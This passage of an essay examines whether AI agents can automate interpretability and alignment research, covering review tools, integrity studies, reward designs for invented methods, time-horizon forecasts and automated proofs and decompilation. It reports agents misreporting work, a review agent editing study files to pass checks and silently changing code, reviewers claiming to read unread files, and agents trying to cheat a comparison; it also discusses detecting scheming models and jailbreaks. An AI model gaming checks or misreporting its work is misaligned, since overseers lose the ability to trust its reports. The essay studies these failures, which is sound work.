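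Over 90% of the studies failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. These figures overstate the problems, because the checklist includes minor faults such as duplicated code, and a study failed an item if any one of three automated reviews failed it. But some faults were serious. In a replication of the circuit for indirect object identification, the circuit kept −4.2% of the model's preference for the right name, so it slightly preferred the wrong one. The agent still wrote that the result "strongly supports" its hypothesis, possibly because it remembered the published conclusion. In a study of how models handle unanswerable questions, ablating the supposed circuit had less effect than ablating random components (0.73 times as much).

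The human experts found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and another 51 that the experts had missed. For example, it detected that an agent had calculated a correlation from only the first 20 examples without saying so. The 20 failures that only the experts found included a score that an agent reported as an average over several tasks when it came from just one.

We can use the overlap to estimate how many failures both the experts and MechEvalAgent missed. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of the 87 failures the experts found, or 77%. If it also caught 77% of the failures the experts missed, the 51 it found were out of about 66, and both missed around 15. The true number is probably higher, because a fault that is hard for a person to notice may also be hard for an AI to notice. Neither was likely to find a fault that wasn't on the checklist.

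The comparison has other weaknesses. The three experts helped write the paper, each study had only one expert reviewer, and the experts also rated the quality of MechEvalAgent's reviews (above 4.7 out of 5). In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a study's files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this, and when told to rerun code exactly, it occasionally changed the code without reporting the change. Stricter controls nearly eliminated the edits.

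Even so, the results suggest that human review is imperfect too. Human reviewers took 2.2 hours per study on average and missed more than a third of the failures eventually found. MechEvalAgent usually took under 30 minutes to review a study by an agent and about an hour to review one by a human.

### Do newer models make fewer of these mistakes?

Goodfire expected many of its agents' faults to disappear as models improved. The best evidence on this comes from other sciences. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents using 15 published or forthcoming papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. For each paper, a scientist (usually one of its authors) had proposed a follow-up study and set the conditions it had to meet. The agents ran these studies and wrote 135 papers. None met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often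 because they described work the agent hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond fabrication* that outright cheating was rare. Only 1% of the checks for results written directly into the code found any. Far more often, an agent's paper described something close to, but not exactly, what the agent had done, such as 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, or ten repetitions when there were nine. People also traced a sample of numbers by hand and found that about four in five of the unsupported ones appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run.

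The newest models did much better than the others. The table shows how many of each agent's 15 papers passed the integrity check, how often a comparison of paper and code found a mismatch, and what share of the papers' numbers a simple program could trace to the right result. The program misses many matches, so the last column gives minimum figures.

| Agent | Papers that passed | Paper and code didn't match | Numbers traced |
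|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 16% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 28% | 14% |
| Each of the other six | 0 | 56–84% | 8–17% |

GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so it may have favoured its own work. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers instead, OpenAI's agents still ranked ahead. But Opus passed 12 of the 30, while Astra had passed six. The ranking therefore seems more reliable than the pass rates.

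Progress isn't steady, either. Claude Opus 5 failed every time, as did the older Opus 4.8. The low figure for Opus 5.5 in the last column is hard to interpret. Almost all of its numbers appeared somewhere in its files, and it did well on the few headline numbers the judge checked. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect its other numbers are less reliable, but they haven't confirmed this.

AI reviewers may also report checking that they haven't done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files containing planted defects. The tasks included checking mathematical proofs and auditing code. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, it either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the gap. Within the Claude and GPT families,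 the more capable models were no more honest about unread files. The study didn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so it can't show whether the newest models have improved here too.

Reviewing agents reported a planted defect 83% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to spot it, and 2% of the time otherwise. An agent's log is therefore better evidence of a thorough review than the agent's summary, and a program can check the log.

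In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports that AIs oversell their work mostly on large or difficult tasks. If he is right, an agent that is reliable when labeling a neuron may be much less reliable when running a whole study.

### Which studies are easiest to judge?

Some kinds of research leave less room for these mistakes than others. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith orders research by how easily people can evaluate it. In the easiest kind, researchers try to raise a number, such as a model's accuracy at predicting text. Ordinary science is next, where researchers ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what else it predicts. Carlsmith puts mathematics at the same level because people are good at checking proofs. The hardest kind is conceptual research, including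 philosophy and forecasts of the distant future. People can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it.

He classifies research by how people can check it, not by how much originality it requires. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it counts as ordinary science because it made predictions that physicists could test.

Interpretability includes all three kinds. Making a lie detector more accurate on a fixed benchmark and lowering an autoencoder's reconstruction error are both about improving a number. Explaining how a model completes a sentence is ordinary science. Carlsmith places circuit analysis in this group because researchers can test an explanation by intervening on the model.

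Other questions look conceptual. Experiments alone can't settle what should count as an explanation, or how reassured researchers should be when a search for hidden goals finds nothing. Choosing between two accounts that pass every available test, like those Méloux and colleagues found for XOR, is also a conceptual problem until someone thinks of a test that distinguishes them. A new theory of which units to study needn't be purely conceptual, because researchers could test whether it makes better predictions.

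The ordering fits what AI has achieved so far in alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave Claude agents a problem with a clear score, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic reports that two human researchers recovered 23% of the performance lost to the weak supervision in seven days, and that the agents did better. But The Decoder reports that the gains vanished in production. The agents could use the score to find which method worked best on the test, but not whether it would work elsewhere.

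### How honest agents could still mislead

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, has made the most detailed case against relying on AI-run research for safety. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to decide whether the next is safe. They assume that the agents aren't scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of their own, but worry that the research could still look convincing and be badly wrong.

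Researchers have to use indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and readings of a model's activations, to judge whether a powerful model is safe, because they can't test this by releasing it and watching for a catastrophe. This kind of judgement has no clear criteria for success, and people make systematic errors in it. If people train AI agents by rewarding research that looks right to them, the agents will learn to repeat the errors that people don't notice.

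People make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' errors to be harder to find. Training removes only the mistakes that reviewers catch. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model under study that it is being tested. Agents can also produce more research than people have time to review, and they may eventually use arguments that people can't follow.

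A safety assessment can be wrong even when every study in it is sound, because the studies may share an assumption. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming, and then ten interpretability studies search it for signs of scheming and find none. Each study would miss a scheming model one time in three and never raises a false alarm. If the misses are independent, the chance that all ten would miss a scheming model is (1/3)¹⁰, and the probability that the model is scheming falls to about 1 in 59,000.

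Now suppose all ten assume that scheming would appear as a particular pattern of activations, and there is a 10% chance that this is wrong and every study would miss it. The probability that the model is scheming is then

0.1 / (1 + 0.1) ≈ 9%

or about 1 in 11. Another hundred studies with the same assumption would barely change it. Agents built from the same model are likely to share assumptions of this kind, and the people who review their work may share them too.

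In most sciences, later work eventually exposes such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research can't depend on this process, because a company might release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

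Much interpretability research doesn't carry this risk. A mistaken account of how GPT-2 completes a sentence harms nobody, and another team can correct it. The argument therefore applies mainly when a company uses interpretability to decide whether a model is safe, and is a weaker objection to the claim that AI could soon run ordinary interpretability studies. Jacob Pfau, one of the paper's four authors, forecasts early automation himself, but his forecast depends on automatic verification, so it is compatible with the argument.

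### Known answers and independent checks

One reply is to give agents only work that benchmarks can measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) does this for problems such as deception and flattery, using tests chosen in advance to check whether a fix works. Its agents, built with Claude Opus 4.8, closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score on ten such problems. Anthropic reports that Claude also outscored 28 human safety researchers, although the researchers had at most eight hours each and couldn't revise their proposals. Using benchmarks avoids much of the difficulty, but someone still has to decide whether a good score means the model is safer.

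Another reply is to test the whole process on problems with known answers. Carlsmith suggests inserting mistakes into research and seeing whether people can find them with AI help. He also suggests keeping recent results out of a model's training data, then checking whether people who aren't experts in the field can use the model to reproduce them. Bowkis and colleagues propose similar tests, including one in which an AI hides errors in a collection of papers and a second team tries to find them. Haklay and colleagues found that agents can remember or guess published answers, so the answers in these tests have to be new to the model.

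Interpretability has an advantage here because researchers can create new problems with known answers whenever they need them, by training a model to follow a rule they chose, as they did for Pando. A biologist can't build a mouse whose way of recognising a smell is known in advance. But the artificial problems may be easier than natural ones, or just different. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on small artificial circuits, for example, didn't carry over to a natural one.

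Independent replication catches a different set of errors. MechEvalAgent has a fresh agent repeat each study from its plan and code, without seeing the report, so that it can't copy the conclusions. This should expose invented data and miscalculated results, but it won't expose a bad method, because the second agent follows the same plan. To catch a bad method, the second agent would have to start from the original question alone. In the example of the ten studies, adding one study that didn't share the assumption would be a better check than adding a hundred that did.

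Carlsmith also points out that people rarely judge research by its content alone. They trust a colleague's work partly because they know the colleague is trying to get the right answer. With an AI, they have much less evidence of this. He hopes that studying how AI behaves on tasks people can check will show how far to trust it on tasks they can't. He also expects companies to work hard on the problem, because they need AI for other work that is difficult to evaluate, such as planning a business strategy.

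None of these methods requires a person to read every study. Suppose one in ten of an agent's studies has a serious flaw. If people review 30 at random, the chance that they pick only sound ones is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. At 2.2 hours each, the reviews would take 66 hours, whether the agent had produced 300 studies or 30,000. But the chance of finding nothing wrong is that low only if reviewers recognise every serious flaw they see. If they notice only 63% of them, the share of all known failures that the experts found in the MechEvalAgent comparison, it rises to about 14%. Reviewing more studies also won't reveal a flaw that people can't recognise.

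## Could AI be trained to invent better interpretability methods?

People can also judge an interpretability method by its results, without reading the studies that use it. A good method should help someone predict what a model will do, and a program can check those predictions. Jacob Pfau's 2025 forecast of early automation relies on judging methods by their results. He proposes training an AI to invent interpretability methods and rewarding it according to how useful each one is.

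### A reward for useful methods

The proposal involves two AI agents. One, the inventor, writes a new method as code. The code runs once on the model under study and produces a summary of it, which might be a set of features, a list of circuits or something nobody has thought of yet. The other agent, the solver, uses this summary to do tasks that the inventor has never seen. Pfau compares this to ordinary science, in which a theory developed from one set of observations must correctly predict another.

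He writes the inventor's reward as

R = Eₜ[ Rₜ( Eₓ[ I(x, t, v) ] ) ]

Here I is the method, and v is the summary it produces from the model before anyone has chosen a task. Each task t contains many cases x, and I(x, t, v) is the answer the method leads to in case x. Eₓ averages over the cases in a task, Rₜ turns the result into a score for the task, and Eₜ averages the scores over all tasks.

A capable solver could do many of the tasks without any method, so its accuracy alone would prove little. Pfau therefore scores the improvement. A simple version would be

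Rₜ = (A₁ − A₀) + c(F₀ − F₁)

where A is the solver's accuracy and F is the computation it uses, with the method (1) and without it (0). The constant c sets how much a saving in computation is worth. The computation that produced v doesn't count, so a method can study the model at great length once and then save a little on every task.

One of Pfau's example tasks is to predict which piece of training data would most improve a model at some skill. Suppose each case has a different skill and 200 candidate pieces of data. To find the right answer, researchers train 200 copies of the model, one on each piece, and test them all. This is slow, but they do it only once per case and can then grade any number of methods against the stored answers. With invented numbers, a round of training might go like this:

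1. The inventor practises on other tasks, such as predicting how much each example in a prompt contributes to the model's answer. It then writes a method.
2. The method runs on the model and produces v.
3. The solver attempts the data task without v. It trains 20 copies per case on the most promising pieces and picks the best piece 40% of the time.
4. The solver tries again with v, which helps it narrow down the candidates. It trains only six copies and is right 60% of the time.
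5. If c is 0.01 per copy, the score is 0.20 + 0.01 × 14 = 0.34. The inventor's reward is the average of such scores over all the held-out tasks. Training adjusts the inventor to earn more, and it writes another method.

The solver stays the same throughout, so any improvement has to come from the method. In Pfau's first version, the solver couldn't query the model under study. A commenter's questions led him to notice this, and he suggested allowing the solver a limited number of queries.

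### Which tasks would work?

Pfau wants tasks whose outcomes are easy to check but hard to predict from the model's behaviour, and where knowledge of the model's internals could make prediction easier. Every task must be easy to check, but a task that fails either of the other conditions only slows the inventor's learning. The tasks don't have to be about safety. His other examples include estimating the best performance any prompt could get out of a model, and predicting whether a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training) will work on new requests.

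Keeping some tasks hidden is meant to avoid rewarding methods that work on only one task. A probe for one concept, for example, might do very well on the task it was made for and be useless on the next. A more general probe, such as one that measures how confident the model is on any subject, would still earn some reward. Pfau accepts this because such a probe detects something real.

The tasks as a group also have to give the best white-box method an advantage over the best black-box one, which could be difficult. In the Pando experiments, a simple program that used no internal information did about as well as plain gradients. If the same were true of Pfau's tasks, the inventor might do just as well by ignoring the model's internals.

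He expects about 25 tasks to be enough for training, validation and a final test. That seems barely enough if an agent tries thousands of methods. Suppose five tasks are for validation and five for the final test, and that a useless method is as likely to help as to hurt on each task. It then has a 1 in 32 chance of helping on all five validation tasks, so about 31 of every 1,000 useless methods would do so. About one of those would also help on all five test tasks. Researchers could also use the size of the gains to judge methods, but more tasks would be safer.

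Pfau rules out letting an AI judge grade the answers, because an inventor trained against a judge would gradually learn the judge's biases instead of learning about the network. This excludes some of the tasks that matter most for safety. For example, researchers want a method that finds the situations in which a model would behave badly, but deciding what counts as bad behaviour requires a judge. Pfau would train the inventor on other tasks of a similar form and then apply the resulting method to this one, but even then he is unsure how much optimisation the judge could withstand.

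He treats interpretability differently from research on corrigibility or power-seeking because of the same requirement. He argues that the problem in those areas is to make a vague concept precise, so anyone who could write down the metric in advance would already have solved it.

This contrast is weaker than it seems. Interpretability has its own unsolved conceptual problem, since nobody has satisfactorily defined a good explanation. Pfau avoids this problem by rewarding usefulness, and researchers can do something similar outside interpretability, as Anthropic did for deception and flattery. Pfau's argument separates questions that have a good metric from questions that don't, and both kinds exist inside and outside interpretability.

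### What might the AI invent?

Pfau gives probabilities for where progress would stall for a year or more after this kind of training first succeeds.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| The method translates the whole network into concepts that people share | 5% |
| Features, circuits or their successors account for much of the network's performance | 35% |
| The method is a bag of separate tools for different tasks, with no common account of the network | 25% |
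| Methods that only optimise inputs and outputs beat interpretability on every task | 15% |
| Something else | 20% |

For the 35% outcome, Pfau imagines a description of the network that performs about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. GPT-4 performed about that well when an autoencoder's copies replaced some of its activations, but Pfau's description would cover the entire network, which would be a far greater achievement.

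He therefore assigns a 40% probability to outcomes in which people learn something systematic about the model, and another 40% to outcomes in which the reward rises but nobody understands the model any better. A bag of tools could still be valuable. For instance, it might predict which jailbreaks will work, and a company could use those predictions without understanding how the tools produced them.

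Even the 35% outcome would help with some safety problems more than others. Pfau thinks it could help tell whether a model has failed a test on purpose, because the structures involved probably overlap with those that determine the model's best performance, which the inventor would have trained on. He is more doubtful that it could detect a model scheming towards a distant goal. If the plan extends over far longer texts than any in the training tasks, there is no reason to expect the method to have learned to represent it.

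### Is this still interpretability?

The commenter who asked about the solver accepted that the scheme might automate some kind of research, but doubted that it would be interpretability research, since nothing in the reward requires the summary v to make sense to a person. Pfau agreed that the result might not be an interpretability method in the current sense. He still used the word because the method has to work by analysing the model's weights, and a solver with no special training on v has to be able to use it.

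The condition about the solver does force the summary to be readable in a way, since an ordinary AI agent has to get information out of it. Whether people could also read it depends on how similar their needs are to the agent's. An agent can query a database of a million features thousands of times in an afternoon and combine the answers, while a person would want a short account of what matters. Another commenter said researchers would need to check that a better score goes along with better human understanding, a check that Pfau's reward does not include.

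If interpretability means explaining a model's behaviour, the third and fourth outcomes in the table don't count as automating it. They might reduce demand for it, because a company that could predict its model's failures cheaply would have less reason to pay for explanations.

### Scoring explanations by their length

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, has tried to develop a score that would reward understanding more directly. Its idea is that a good explanation is short and leaves little unexplained. For an explanation E of a set of outputs y₁, y₂ and so on, the simplest form of such a score is

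total surprise = length of E + Σ −log₂ P(yᵢ | E)

Both parts are measured in bits, and lower is better. The length of E is the number of bits needed to write the explanation. P(yᵢ | E) is the probability of the model's actual output, given the explanation. An output with probability 1 adds nothing, one with probability 1/2 adds one bit, and one with probability 1/1,000 adds about ten bits.

Suppose a model has made 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, half of them yes. The figures are invented:

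| Explanation | Length | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A short rule, right 95% of the time | 40 | 286 | 326 |
| A longer rule, right 99% of the time | 200 | 81 | 281 |
| A list of all the decisions | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The list predicts everything without explaining anything, and it scores no better than having no explanation. The longer rule wins because its extra accuracy saves more bits than its extra length adds. With only 100 decisions, the short rule would win, with about 69 bits to the longer rule's 208, because there would be too little evidence to justify the extra length.

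A score like this could compare features, circuits and ideas not yet invented on equal terms. It wouldn't need a large collection of tasks, since an inventor could try to lower the total for one behaviour that researchers care about. Pfau thinks a suitable version could also prevent a method from scoring well without explaining anything, because a collection of unrelated tools takes a lot of space to write down.

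Length is hard to measure because the same circuit might take 200 bits in one notation and 2,000 in another, and the notation that suits circuits may not suit features. Pfau considers this route less likely to work than his own because it needs a theoretical breakthrough, whereas his reward only has to favour useful methods in practice. But his reward has a similar weak point in the constant c, which sets the exchange rate between accuracy and computation. If the reward works only when c is set precisely, researchers might not be able to run enough trials to find the right value.

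Short explanations aren't always readable either. Very compact code, for example, can be hard to follow. The score also wouldn't settle every dispute, since the two ways of computing XOR that fitted the same small network are about equally long.

### Training an interpreter that people can check

Jacob Steinhardt's essay *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes building readability into the training, in three steps. Researchers choose a task, such as predicting the results of interventions, that an AI could do well only by learning something about another model's internals. They train an assistant on this task with as much data as they can. They also design the assistant so that people can access what it has learned. Steinhardt thinks this approach can combine the field's two aims. Training rewards the assistant for understanding the whole model, which is the ambitious aim, while people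 ask it practical questions whose answers they can often check.

The predictive concept decoder that Huang and colleagues built is his main example. It has two parts, with a narrow channel between them. The *encoder* reads the activations of a small Llama model and reports which concepts are active on each token. If a is the list of activations, the encoder passes on

a′ = W₂ Top₁₆(W₁a + b)

W₁a + b gives a strength for each of 32,768 concepts, Top₁₆ sets all but the 16 strongest to zero, and W₂ turns the result back into a form that a language model can read. The *decoder*, a copy of Llama with extra trained weights, receives only this short list and a question in plain English, which it has to answer. The encoder isn't given the question, so it has to pick out concepts useful for many questions, much as Pfau's inventor has to write a method for tasks it hasn't been shown.

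Most of the training needs no labels. Huang and colleagues split each passage of web text into three stretches of 16 tokens. Llama processed the first two stretches, the encoder took Llama's activations on the second as input, and the decoder used the resulting concepts to predict the third. They then trained the decoder further on questions about Llama's assumptions about its users, such as their jobs or marital status.

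The decoder could often report things that Llama didn't. In one test, Llama had to name a prime number, such as the 9,973rd, which it could do only because the prompt contained the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked afterwards how it got the answer, Llama tended to invent a clever calculation. The decoder revealed the shortcut much more often, as did LatentQA, an earlier system that reads the activations without a narrow channel. In another test, a jailbreak hid a harmful request inside a story about a dream. The decoder recognised what Llama was about to do in 50% of cases, while LatentQA and direct questions to Llama each revealed it in less than 30%.

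Because the decoder receives so few concepts, people can check its surprising answers against them. Llama wrongly answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and in about 30% of cases like this the decoder described Llama as thinking about times and dates. Concepts related to dates were among the most active over 90% of the time. The decoder's answer is also consistent with an earlier finding that suppressing neurons for dates corrects the error.

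A second example is less convincing. When Llama refuses harmful requests, it cites the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time, and a concept for legal matters was active on 48 of 50 harmful prompts. That concept's label also covers full stops and references to future events, so it might be just as active on harmless prompts. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily test why the model refused.

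The narrow channel can make the decoder less successful. On the most complicated jailbreak, removing the channel more than tripled the decoder's success, even though the decoder had never trained without it. The version without the channel also did best on the shortcut test. More training data reduced this disadvantage, but the concepts stopped becoming much easier to interpret at around 100 million tokens. Ordinary sparse autoencoders with 50 active features overtook them at that point, and were also better at picking out a concept that the researchers had inserted into the activations. The researchers set up all these behaviours, and the activation oracles that Karvonen and colleagues tested, which work in a similar way, did not help with behaviour that models had picked up naturally.

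In this work, people invented the method and the AI only learned to apply it. Pfau's AI inventor would take over the inventing, and Huang and colleagues' experience suggests that this might suit an AI quite well. They tried two ways of keeping concepts from falling out of use that failed, before a third kept over 90% of them active. They also expected that training the decoder to match Llama's own predictions would help, but the concepts stopped improving sooner. An agent could run many more such trials, each of which would produce a score.

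Steinhardt's plan could also become more like Pfau's. Huang and colleagues suggest training an agent to find the neurons behind a behaviour, rewarding it when ablating them changes that behaviour and penalising it when other behaviours are disturbed. But Steinhardt also discusses rewarding assistants for helping people understand a model, and suggests that another language model could stand in for the people. That would reintroduce an AI judge, and an assistant might learn to give explanations that satisfy the judge but confuse people.

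### Is the forecast on track?

Pfau based the dates in his forecast on *time horizon*, the length of tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. He guessed that inventing new approaches to interpretability requires a horizon of 40 to 1,000 hours. He combined this guess with a doubling time of 100 to 250 days for horizons to get his range of 2027 to 2030.

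Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published METR's latest figures in November. Public models reach up to 27 hours, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or 110 days, which is near the fast end of Pfau's range. If the trend continues, the time until the horizon reaches H hours is

3.6 × log₂(H / 27) months

This gives about 2 months for 40 hours and 19 months for 1,000, so January 2027 and June 2028.

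Errors in the measurements would shift these dates less than one might expect. Long tasks are the main source of uncertainty, because the benchmark has few of them and METR has often had to guess how long a person would need. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a range from 5.3 to 66. But ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that different ways of handling the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that would move the 1,000-hour date by only about four months.

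A bigger worry is that a doubling in task length can be harder for AI at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling. The best models are already well past 30 minutes, so this is no reason to expect a slowdown now. But 1,000 hours is 37 times as long as anything current models have reached, and the pattern could change again over that range.

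AI also does worse on real research than on benchmarks. The 46% success rate that Udinmwen reported for OpenAI's agents on two-to-four-hour research tasks suggests a horizon of roughly three hours instead of 27. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the task lengths at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. He estimates that the lengths projected from METR's data are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. He adds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied. Some of the failures may have been on tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam discusses.

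The table shows when the horizon would reach each of Pfau's limits from either starting point, with the current doubling time and with the slowest one he considered.

| Starting horizon | Doubling time | 40 hours | 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours (METR) | 3.6 months | January 2027 | June 2028 |
| 27 hours (METR) | 250 days | April 2027 | June 2030 |
| 3 hours (OpenAI's own research) | 3.6 months | January 2028 | May 2029 |
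| 3 hours (OpenAI's own research) | 250 days | June 2029 | August 2032 |

Pfau's prediction is holding up well as a forecast of time horizons. Only the most pessimistic combination misses his range, and only at the 1,000-hour end.

It is harder to say whether a long enough time horizon would be sufficient. METR's 27-hour figure applies to tasks with checkable answers, and interpretability has such tasks only once somebody has built the reward. AI may not be much help in building it yet, since METR's staff judged none of the evaluations that AI designed for them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). People could write 25 tasks themselves, but they would also have to make sure that looking inside the model helps with those tasks.

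Claude Code had a reliable score in the Pando experiments but still found no new source of information inside the models. However, it was an ordinary coding agent working for about a day, and Pfau wants to train an agent on thousands of attempts at inventing methods. The Pando run cost $600, so 10,000 attempts at that price would cost $6 million, which a leading AI company could easily afford. Pfau suggests that companies would have commercial reasons to fund this training, because the same methods could help them get better performance from their models.

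## What do the fields AI has already sped up have in common?

Pfau's dates are a forecast, but AI has already dramatically sped up some kinds of work. Those cases show what makes work easy to automate. Three of them resemble parts of interpretability: proving theorems, rebuilding the source code of video games, and training models to do better on safety benchmarks.

### A proof that a program can check

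Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a gap, and Wiles needed another year to repair it. The published version was 129 pages long.

In September 2026, Anthropic released a computer-checkable version of the proof. Claude agents wrote it in Lean, a programming language for proofs in which no step may be skipped. Dozens of agents worked for 11 days and produced 13 million lines, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. A group led by Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London had been working on the same task since 2024, and mathematicians expected the task to take years.

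The proof succeeds if Lean accepts every step. A second program confirmed that the final line states Fermat's theorem, since Lean would also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who ran the project, occasionally told the agents what to prioritise. People wrote none of the proof, but they built the software that made it possible. The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded using Prove2Me, a platform from Peng's group at Columbia University that tracks which theorems depend on which, so that each agent can see what to prove next.

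Even Lean's checks can fail. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean accept a tiny fake proof of the theorem. The developers have since fixed it, and anyone can recheck any old proof with the new version. Interpretability researchers can also recalculate old scores, but they don't have a score they trust to replace the flawed ones.

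The agents followed a published, simplified version of Wiles's argument, so they didn't have to find the main ideas. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand*, Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to do the same job, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, only what this kind of translation can now do. Anthropic contrasts the result with AI work on the Riemann hypothesis, which produced new mathematics. But checking proofs in Lean is useful for new results too. Claude often writes parts of a new proof in Lean as it goes and seems to use them to test its ideas, so it can find a mistake long before the proof is finished.

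### Rebuilding a video game

Researchers often describe interpretability as reverse engineering, and AI has become very good at reverse engineering video games. Programmers write a game as source code, which a compiler translates into the machine code that players run. Decompilation works backwards from the machine code to source code that people can read and change. In *matching* decompilation, the new source code must compile to exactly the same bytes as the released game with the original compiler.

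TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains that this gives an agent a pass-or-fail test it can run for hours without a person grading its work. A game of moderate size used to take several volunteers years. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that decomp.dev, a website where volunteers shared these projects, announced in October 2026 that it was closing because AI had overrun the community. Its administrator said that AI worked well with guidance and code review from people. In many of the recent successes, AI did the last part of a project after volunteers had worked on it for five or six years.

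*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) shows what can happen without the test. Heumann and several helpers had agents rebuild a popular shooting game over three months. In the first month, three agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it. They got through about 80% of the game, which started up, displayed its menu and loaded maps. The code was very easy to read, but much of it was wrong because the agents had invented some of the game's logic and left out parts that seemed unnecessary. The reviewing agent let many of these changes through, partly because nobody had defined what "correct" meant. It also tended to accept the other agents' comments justifying their changes.

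Heumann then added an automatic comparison with the original. He also put off other goals, such as making the game run on Linux, so the agents only had to reproduce the original behaviour. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* reports that the agents first tried to cheat the comparison, and identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*. By October, 99% of the game's functions were in place and 83% matched the original byte for byte.

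The agents also had more time after the first month, so this isn't a clean experiment. But the early failures look a lot like those of agents that run interpretability studies. In both cases, the agents gave a plausible account and showed visible signs of progress, and an AI reviewer was too easily persuaded.

### What would it mean to match a neural network?

People wrote the source code of a game, so an agent that decompiles it is trying to recover a readable program that once existed. A language model's weights come from training, so nobody ever wrote a readable program for the model, and there may not be a short one to find. There is also no compiler that turns an explanation of a trained model back into its weights, so researchers have to compare behaviour instead of bytes.

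Gao's test does this by putting an explanation in place of part of the model, though no existing technique scores above zero on the strictest versions. On a milder version, the neuron descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablation. This differs from the 83% of functions in Heumann's game, because each of those functions is exactly right and the agents can move on to the next, while the neuron descriptions are only roughly right and small errors can build up. Suppose that replacing one layer with its explanation kept 99% of a model's performance, and that the losses multiplied. Replacing all 60 layers of a model would then keep only about 55% (0.99⁶⁰).

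Even a perfect match wouldn't guarantee understanding, because a copy of the model's weights would behave identically and explain nothing. Decompilation has a milder form of this problem, since strange code can produce the right bytes by exploiting a compiler quirk. Lewis, in *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games*, wants matching code to also look like something a developer of the time could plausibly have written, which the byte comparison can't test.

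The comparison also doesn't check comments or variable names, because the compiler throws them away. A function that calculates damage to a player could match perfectly even if its comment described it as code for playing music. A neuron's label, such as "the colour blue", is more like the comment than the code. To test the label, researchers have to make predictions from it, as in the simulation score, and that brings back the problems of vague labels and easy test passages.

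A matching program would also be less valuable for a language model than for a game. Fans want a game's source code so they can modify the game or run it on a new machine, and a matching program lets them do this even if they don't understand all of it. A company that owns a language model can already run and retrain it, so a second program that behaved the same way would be of little use unless it were easier to understand.

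### Training models against safety benchmarks

Benchmarks are weaker checks than Lean or a byte comparison, but AI has made progress with them too. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe an experiment in which Claude agents outscored 28 human safety researchers. The agents tried to fix ten problems in small open models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information.

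Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, thought of a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. Another AI checked that the code matched the paper and broke no rules, such as the ban on using benchmark questions as training data. The code then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the result. The agents shared their results and kept going for up to 48 hours.

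On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

g = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

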